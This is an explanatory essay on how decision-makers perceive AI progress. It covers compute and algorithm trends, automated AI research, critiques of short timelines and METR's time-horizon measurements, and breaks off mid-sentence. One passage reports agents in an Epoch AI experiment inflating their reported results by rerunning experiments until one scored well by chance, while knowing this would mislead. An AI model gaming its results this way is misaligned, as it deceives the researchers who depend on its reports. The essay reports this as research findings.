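# What policymakers and AI lab leaders understand about the pace of AI progress

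## What it means for decision-makers to share an understanding of AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly in recent years, and governments and companies now make decisions whose merits depend on how fast that improvement continues. Fairly few people make these decisions. They are legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff, and the leaders of the companies that build the most capable systems. Legislators pass laws and approve budgets. Officials write the export rules that determine which countries can buy advanced AI chips. Inside the companies, a few executives choose which research to pursue, when to release a model, and to whom. In September 2026, for instance, the developer Anthropic released one model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only approved users could get Mythos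 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. To make a choice like that, executives have to judge what people could do with the model if they misused it.

Laws can also depend on beliefs about AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is a proxy for capability, based on the assumption that the most capable models will be those trained with the most computation. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below the threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent gain, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower. AI companies usually keep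 these figures from their competitors, so legislators could hardly have checked the assumption themselves.

### The basic terms

The quantity in the California law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which each model gets a score. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

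Other terms refer to AI that may come later, and people use them less consistently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, but definitions vary a good deal. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In a March 2025 submission to the White House, which Redwood Research discussed in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company defined it partly as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. A system could match an ordinary office worker at every task and still fall far short of that standard. Two officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore agree about the technology but define AGI differently.

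Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so a very capable system that hardly anyone adopted would not qualify. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of this work AI does, how well people oversee the agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

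### Perceiving, comprehending and projecting

Understanding AI progress involves several kinds of knowledge, which the older field of situation awareness (or "situational awareness") offers a useful way to separate. The field grew mainly out of investigations of aviation accidents, in some of which trained crews with working instruments misunderstood what was happening. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with complex equipment, gave the standard definition in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises its three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will probably do next. For example, a pilot perceives that the altimeter reads 3,000 feet and is falling, comprehends that the ground below is at 2,500 feet, and projects how long the aircraft has before it hits the ground.

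For AI, perception means knowing the basic measurements of progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score on this index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A minister who has never heard of any such result, and who last tried a chatbot in 2023, lacks this first level of understanding, whatever else they know about technology.

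Comprehension is harder than perception, because people can misinterpret a result they have read correctly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives an example. One test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated computer network that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into and work through. No model completed it until the testers allowed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With a smaller budget, a model runs out of tokens before it finishes, and this affects the longest tasks first. So an official who reads "no model passed" on a low-budget test may still draw the wrong conclusion about what an attacker with more money could do.

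Projection adds a claim about the future, which current evidence supports but cannot settle. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company issued a day apart in November 2026. In the safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a filing with the US securities regulator, it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A legislator who saw only the safety report would understand the situation rather differently from one who saw only the filing.

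Decision-makers who share awareness at all three levels can still reach different decisions. Two ministers could agree on the readings, what those readings mean and what is likely to happen over the next two years, but vote differently because one gives more weight to economic growth and the other to security.

The comparison with aviation is also imperfect. A pilot's instruments are in the cockpit, whereas many of the best measurements of AI are held by companies with commercial reasons to withhold or advertise them. A crew's beliefs don't change the height of the ground, but beliefs about AI progress partly determine its pace by influencing investment, regulation and the choice of research projects.

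The phrase "situational awareness" became popular in debates about AI policy after June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, published a 165-page series of essays titled *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He argued from trends in computing power and algorithms that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He estimated that only "a few hundred people" had situational awareness, most of them at AI companies or elsewhere in San Francisco. Axios (2024) included that line in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, its digest of the essays for a general audience.

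On the way, the meaning shifted. An accident investigator can compare what the crew believed with where the aircraft was. Aschenbrenner applied the term to people who shared a particular expectation about the coming years, which nobody could yet compare with anything, and he allowed that it remained to be seen whether they were right. He also had a financial interest in the matter, having launched the essays alongside an investment fund for AGI, as The New Atlantis recounted in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. When somebody now complains that a parliament lacks situational awareness, the complaint may be that its members don't know what current models can do, which a good briefing could fix. Or it may be that they don't share Aschenbrenner's forecast, and that could be a reasonable disagreement. (AI safety researchers were already using the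 same phrase before 2024 for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test. That is a separate subject.)

### Private belief, mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Endsley's levels describe one person's understanding. Laws and agreements between companies depend on many people, so it also matters what each person thinks the others think.

A private belief is one that a person holds, whatever others believe. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it. It is common knowledge when every member also knows that every member knows it, knows that they all know that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student knows this but may think that nobody else does. When one of them says aloud that the instructor will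 be late again, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but now they all know that they all know.

Announcing a fact that everyone already knows can change what people do, as the encyclopedia's barbecue puzzle demonstrates. Suppose that two diners in a group have sauce on their faces. Each can see everyone's face but their own, so the whole group already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped it off. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Since the other didn't, both conclude that they are messy too, and they wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have concluded anything from the other's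 failure to move.

Imagine ten legislators who have each privately concluded that AI is improving fast enough to justify a law requiring outside tests of frontier models. Each would back the bill publicly if at least four colleagues did too, since a lone sponsor risks looking like a crank. But each wrongly assumes that the other nine regard AI as ordinary software, so all ten keep quiet and nobody sponsors the bill. Each then takes the others' silence as a sign that they are unconcerned, which reinforces the mistake.

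Suppose next that a pollster interviews them all and sends each a confidential letter saying that all ten are convinced. Each now knows the others' views, but legislator A does not know that anyone else received a letter. As far as A can tell, B still expects to stand alone and will stay silent, and so will the rest. A therefore still expects fewer than four colleagues to speak up and does nothing, so correcting each legislator's false belief privately can leave their behaviour unchanged.

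A public statement, by contrast, can show legislators what to expect from their colleagues, and each can act on that expectation even if the statement contains no news about AI. Suppose an organiser drafts an open letter for ten legislators and promises to publish it only once five have signed. Signing is then safe, because no name will be published with fewer than four others. Once the letter is out, the other five can see who signed and that everyone else can see it too, so they can join at no more risk than they were willing to take from the start.

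Small differences in legislators' willingness to speak up can greatly change the outcome. In a version of the example where one legislator will speak up alone, another needs one colleague to have gone first, another needs two, and so on up to nine, a single speech brings out all ten in turn. If the legislator who needed one predecessor needs two instead, nobody follows the first speaker. Legislators hold the same opinions about AI in both cases, but an outside observer would count ten as convinced in the first and only one in the second.

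Applying this to a real parliament requires some qualifications. People can only know what is true, and much of what they say about the future of AI may turn out false. Strictly speaking, then, a group that openly shares a view about AI has common belief, a weaker notion that philosophers have also analysed, and that belief may be mistaken. A public signature is also imperfect evidence of conviction, since the last legislators to sign may be following their colleagues. Common knowledge doesn't force anyone to act, either. If each of the ten expects the others to hold back regardless, holding back remains the sensible choice. Evidence from climate politics also suggests that any effect may be modest. Experiments that told people how many others shared their views produced only small and short-lived changes in attitudes and intentions.

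Something like the ten legislators' predicament seems to occur in AI policy. In *Best practices already exist*, an advocate who works with European and multilateral institutions mentions about ten civil-society organisations that privately believed AI could threaten human survival but jointly signed a document that named no risks. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, describes dinners at which people worried about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and a sitting elected official answered that he feared self-improving AI would wipe out humanity. Both accounts give little idea of how common the pattern is, because they come from campaigners, who choose which stories to tell. The campaign group ControlAI responds to this pattern by asking British parliamentarians for public statements to create common knowledge, as García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from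 Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

AI companies face a version of the same problem, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and that each wait at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The two companies now have each other's figures, and both know this.

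Decision-makers may still read the same figures differently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI had measured the loss on text from its own codebase, and as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write useful code. The faster fall in loss therefore doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times faster, and two companies could agree on the loss data but disagree about whether it was time to stop.

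### Three questions for the evidence

Benchmarks, official tests and company records provide evidence of what is true of AI progress, but they can be hard to understand, as AISI's token budgets illustrate. The main evidence of what decision-makers believe about that progress comes from surveys, speeches and signatures, though the example of the ten legislators shows that silence does not necessarily mean indifference. What changes decision-makers' beliefs is probably the hardest of the three to establish. A briefing or a dramatic event can come just before a public change of position without having caused it, and the person may have changed their mind long before saying so.

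## The argument that transformative AI may be near, and the arguments against it

Most people who expect transformative AI within a few years rely on some version of the same argument. It has four premises:

1. AI companies use several times more computing power each year.
2. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the same computing power produces a more capable model.
3. Further training and better tools turn a model that predicts text into an agent that can complete long tasks.
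4. Agents that can do AI research will speed up the search for better algorithms and training methods. That search will produce better agents, which will speed it up again.

The first three claims could be true without the fourth, in which case AI would keep improving at roughly the pace human researchers can sustain. Someone could also accept all four and still doubt that the economy will change soon, because a capable system has little effect until people use it. Two ministers who both call themselves sceptics may therefore doubt different things.

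### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays contain the best-known version of the argument. He measured progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines the number of operations in a training run with the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations gives a company ten times as much effective compute on the same chips.

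He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by a factor of roughly 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) a year. The two gains multiply, so effective compute grows about 10 times a year. Over four years it grows about 10,000 times, with compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of 100.

Aschenbrenner turned this number into a claim about abilities by comparing models with people. Over four years, a similar gain had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he likened to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he likened to a smart high-school student. He argued that another gain of that size could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies of that model might then do a decade of algorithmic research in under a year. At half an order of magnitude per year of research, that decade of work would make algorithms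 100,000 times more efficient.

The comparison with people is much less certain than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that nobody has measured how much compute it takes to match the best AI researchers, so forecasters have to rely on "vibes". But if an automated researcher needs 100 times more effective compute than Aschenbrenner supposed, tenfold annual growth would make up the difference in two years. A slowdown in growth would matter far more, as would a need for some research ability that extra effective compute doesn't provide.

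### Compute and algorithms

Spending on computing has kept up with Aschenbrenner's trend. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, compared with the 3.2-fold annual growth used in the calculation. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

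Individual training runs seem to have grown much more slowly, at least at Anthropic. Most outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a hundredfold increase would mean runs of about 2 × 10^27 by 2027. Yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, a twentieth of that amount. Vladimir Nesov noted in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that "most" allows for exceptions, so the largest Claude models may have used more.

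Like McCandlish, Kaplan credits better algorithms. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Outsiders can't check this in detail. Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms its models use or how much each contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) pointed out.

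An outside estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, nearly double Aschenbrenner's figure. Over four years, that compounds to about 1,300-fold (6^4). If training compute also grew a hundredfold, effective compute would rise about 130,000-fold, well above Aschenbrenner's 10,000. If training compute didn't grow at all, algorithms alone would take a little over five years to reach 10,000. So if training runs stop growing, officials shouldn't conclude that progress is about to stop.

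That calculation treats compute and algorithms as independent, but some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and would have needed 10^26 to match it with its 2025 algorithms, a gain of about 3.3 times. If it instead uses the new algorithms in a run of 10^25, the size of its 2025 run, the old ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5 times. So part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from the larger run. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right.

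Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. The premise that compute grows is therefore fairly well supported, but much of the growth is happening outside the training runs that Aschenbrenner counted.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

In 2024 the vaguest part of the argument was the claim that further training and tools would turn models into agents. Aschenbrenner called these improvements "unhobbling" and left them out of his sum. They have since been a major source of progress.

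Models that predict text about equally well can still differ widely in capability. In loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-4o and the later o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3 had one of 0.902. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149, as 机器之心 reports. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check or a human rating determines which attempts the training reinforces.

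Claude models followed the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. He notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, so comparisons with its oldest models may be somewhat off. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, so both stages are now contributing.

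Companies use the resulting agents heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That figure is weak evidence about the pace of research, because agents make coding so easy that engineers may now ship code nobody would have bothered to write before. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that most people he meets at frontier companies now code entirely through AI systems, and that AI has therefore automated a major component of AI research. It is less clear whether AI can automate the rest.

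### Whether AI research can speed itself up

METR has taken the closest outside look at this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

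The estimate is rough. The new pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't judge how well it supports the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

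A different objection concerns the 80%. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. If AI doubles the effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles its research compute, the rate doubles. Allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow the acceleration more than METR's figure implies.

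Even a real doubling might not lead to further doublings. Whether it does depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Researchers often measure this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the total research done so far takes 12 months. If r is 2, that doubling makes algorithms four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work but takes only six months, and the one after that takes three. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only about 41%, and the next doubling takes 17 months. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

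Nobody has a reliable value for r. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings similarly and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) But a bottleneck may not be visible until it slows progress, so failing to see one is only moderate evidence that none exists.

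### What agents can do without researchers

METR's assessment concerned AI that works alongside some of the world's most skilled researchers. Two experiments in 2026 tested agents that had to work on their own.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

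Both models inflated their reported results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored well by chance. Their recorded reasoning shows that they did this despite predicting that it would inflate the result. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the original, so models seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

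Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, set a broader task. They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents abandoned them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When an automated review found problems, they mostly added caveats.

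Both experiments were small, and neither tested the strongest models of December 2026. Epoch AI used one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. The reviewers in the Kirgis experiment knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own approach. Some of the failures in the two experiments may also have come from the software that organised the agents' work, which a developer could improve without a better model. Still, in both experiments the agents were competent at engineering but poor at judging which results to believe or pursue.

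This doesn't contradict METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up. Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, explains why. If a fraction p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose agents do half of AI research a hundred times faster, and people do the other half at the old speed. Research as a whole then becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) times faster, or just under two. If agents do 95% of the work, the figure is about 17. An observed doubling is therefore compatible with agents that can't yet do research alone, and automating the rest would have very large consequences. Optimists and sceptics mostly disagree about how long that will take.

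### Kannegieter's critique, two years on

Two months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the national-security site Lawfare published a detailed reply, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024). It argued that the forecast of AGI by 2027 relied on several leaps of faith. Kannegieter said that overcoming the obstacles would take new methods and more time, not that they were permanent. He also said that leaders who believed they were in a three-year race for survival could justify almost anything. He thought a decade's delay would leave time for safety research and for building trust between countries.

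He first objected to Aschenbrenner's use of a single scale for people and models. GPT-4 could do things few high-school students can, such as writing a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but it also made mistakes few of them would make, such as inventing legal cases. A single scale hides these differences, so extending the line from "high-school student" to "researcher" may not mean much. This criticism has held up well. The agents in the 2026 experiments were far better than most people at writing code but worse than a careful graduate student at noticing that a result was noise.

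His claim that language models cannot reason has fared much worse. Kannegieter cited failures at arithmetic with long numbers, at small adjustments to code, and at the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best system scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. That December, the test's organisers announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% using a large amount of computing power. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving 93.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, according to Import AI. Kannegieter's argument depended on what models would be unable to do, and they can now do most of the things he listed, though it is still debatable whether the process inside the model counts as "reasoning".

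Data was another of his leaps. Analysts expected developers to run out of high-quality public text by about 2028, and he doubted that synthetic data could replace it. Reinforcement learning has eased this constraint, since a model can learn from its own attempts at a problem as long as something can check the answer. But Kannegieter also noted that much expertise exists only in experts' heads, and that the training methods behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, relied on a clear win or loss, which most real tasks lack. This was perceptive, because models have improved fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, and agents still struggle with other tasks.

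He also worried about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that models produce. Errors accumulate over a long project. If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable and nobody corrects mistakes, the project succeeds only 37% of the time. Models now complete much longer tasks than in 2024, so they must make fewer mistakes or catch more of them. But the misleading write-ups that Owen and Bye found are a related problem, and perhaps a worse one for research, because people then have to check everything an agent reports.

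Finally, Kannegieter wrote that scale would not deliver AGI in three years without additional innovation. In a sense he was right, since much of the progress since came from reinforcement learning and better algorithms. However, companies found those innovations within months, and people who argued for short timelines had always assumed that such innovations would continue.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

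Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable models would change the world over decades, as other general-purpose technologies have. This objection differs from Kannegieter's doubt that models would become capable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they did not use "normal" to mean unimportant.

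"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to use those products, and the slower spread of new habits, organisations and laws. Each stage has its own obstacles, and better models remove only some of them. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and reorganised work around electric power. Institutions in medicine and criminal justice have good reasons to be slower still, because their mistakes do serious harm. On this view, a model could pass every exam for doctors while hospitals spent years working out who was liable for its errors.

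If this objection is correct, transformative AI would be delayed even if every premise about capability were true. Evidence of AI progress therefore does little to weaken the objection.

One reply is that current models aren't good enough yet, and that adoption will follow quickly once they are. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that the organisation would apply to an employee's work. Someone would still have had to reject or revise every output, so the models saved much less than 65% of the labour. But Fable 5.1 usually produced acceptable basic charts in one try, and Epoch AI began to automate that step in its daily work. If most tasks follow this pattern, the economic effects of AI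 could stay modest for a long time and then grow quickly as models become good enough to take over one task after another.

Epoch AI is a small organisation of AI researchers, and it could change how it makes charts without asking anyone. A hospital or a tax office can't adopt a model that easily. Aschenbrenner argued that sufficiently capable agents would work like remote employees, so an organisation could hire them without redesigning itself. That may be true for much office work, but it doesn't resolve questions of liability, licensing or public consent.

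The objection is weakest inside the AI companies, which is where automated AI research would take off if it does. These companies adopt their own tools at once, face few rules on how they do research, and have strong incentives to reorganise around agents, so the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe affect them least. But Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where they argue that research has its own bottlenecks, including limits on compute and the need for data from real-world experiments. They acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the study, and say they recruited some collaborators who did not share it.

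### What each side would expect next

Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so a minister who hears only that a new model has set a record learns little about which side is right. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

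If AI is starting to speed up AI research, the pace of progress should keep increasing even after allowing for the extra chips that companies buy for experiments. Agents should also become able to do what they failed to do in tests in 2026, which was to invent techniques as good as human ones they hadn't seen and to write papers that expert reviewers accept. Lorica reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

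Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains on work that a computer can check, such as making existing models cheaper to run, but doubt that these gains will add up to explosive progress. If they are right, agents should continue to do poorly on open-ended questions, and companies should find that each speed-up exposes another slow step. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly, and Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its own. A run of clear successes with new models and new research questions would be hard to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's view, while a year of failures despite much higher benchmark scores would be evidence against explosive progress.

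Tests of research ability would not settle the dispute about adoption. The most useful evidence on that would be how long ordinary organisations take to hand a task to a model once it can do the task to a professional standard. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this delay to last years in most of the economy, and longer where errors are dangerous. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's picture of AI as a remote employee would expect it to shrink to months.

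## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

Many arguments about the pace of AI progress start from one chart, which METR first published in March 2025. It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

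METR posts its results on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also describes the procedure. METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

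Next, an AI agent attempts the same tasks six times each, within time and token limits. METR checks the runs for cheating, first with software and then with human reviewers.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off. When t equals H, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

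Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 risk report in which METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. Such a curve through those two points has b = 2/3 and predicts 20% success on tasks that take a person 96 hours, more than two working weeks. So a model with a 12-hour horizon sometimes completes much longer tasks, but it fails one in five tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

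A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though some readers take the name to mean how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon. On tasks that take people about 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

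### From seven months to less than four

The original chart showed the best models' time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated this estimate with a larger set of 228 tasks. On the new set, the time horizon was about three and a half minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

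Part of that speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The old task set gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, with a largely overlapping group of models. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

By then the tasks were already becoming too easy for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in mid-January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May it warned on the chart that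 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

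Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's estimates of time horizons more than its estimate of how fast they are growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every estimate of human time is too high by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too long by that proportion and the growth rate stays the same. The analysis could not test whether METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

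Another reanalysis, Fithian's (2026) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed this range between early 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. This can't explain the growth that followed, which was all above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of an hour, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had reached more than five hours, a doubling about every 3.7 months.

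### What the doubling time implies

If a horizon starts at H0 and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

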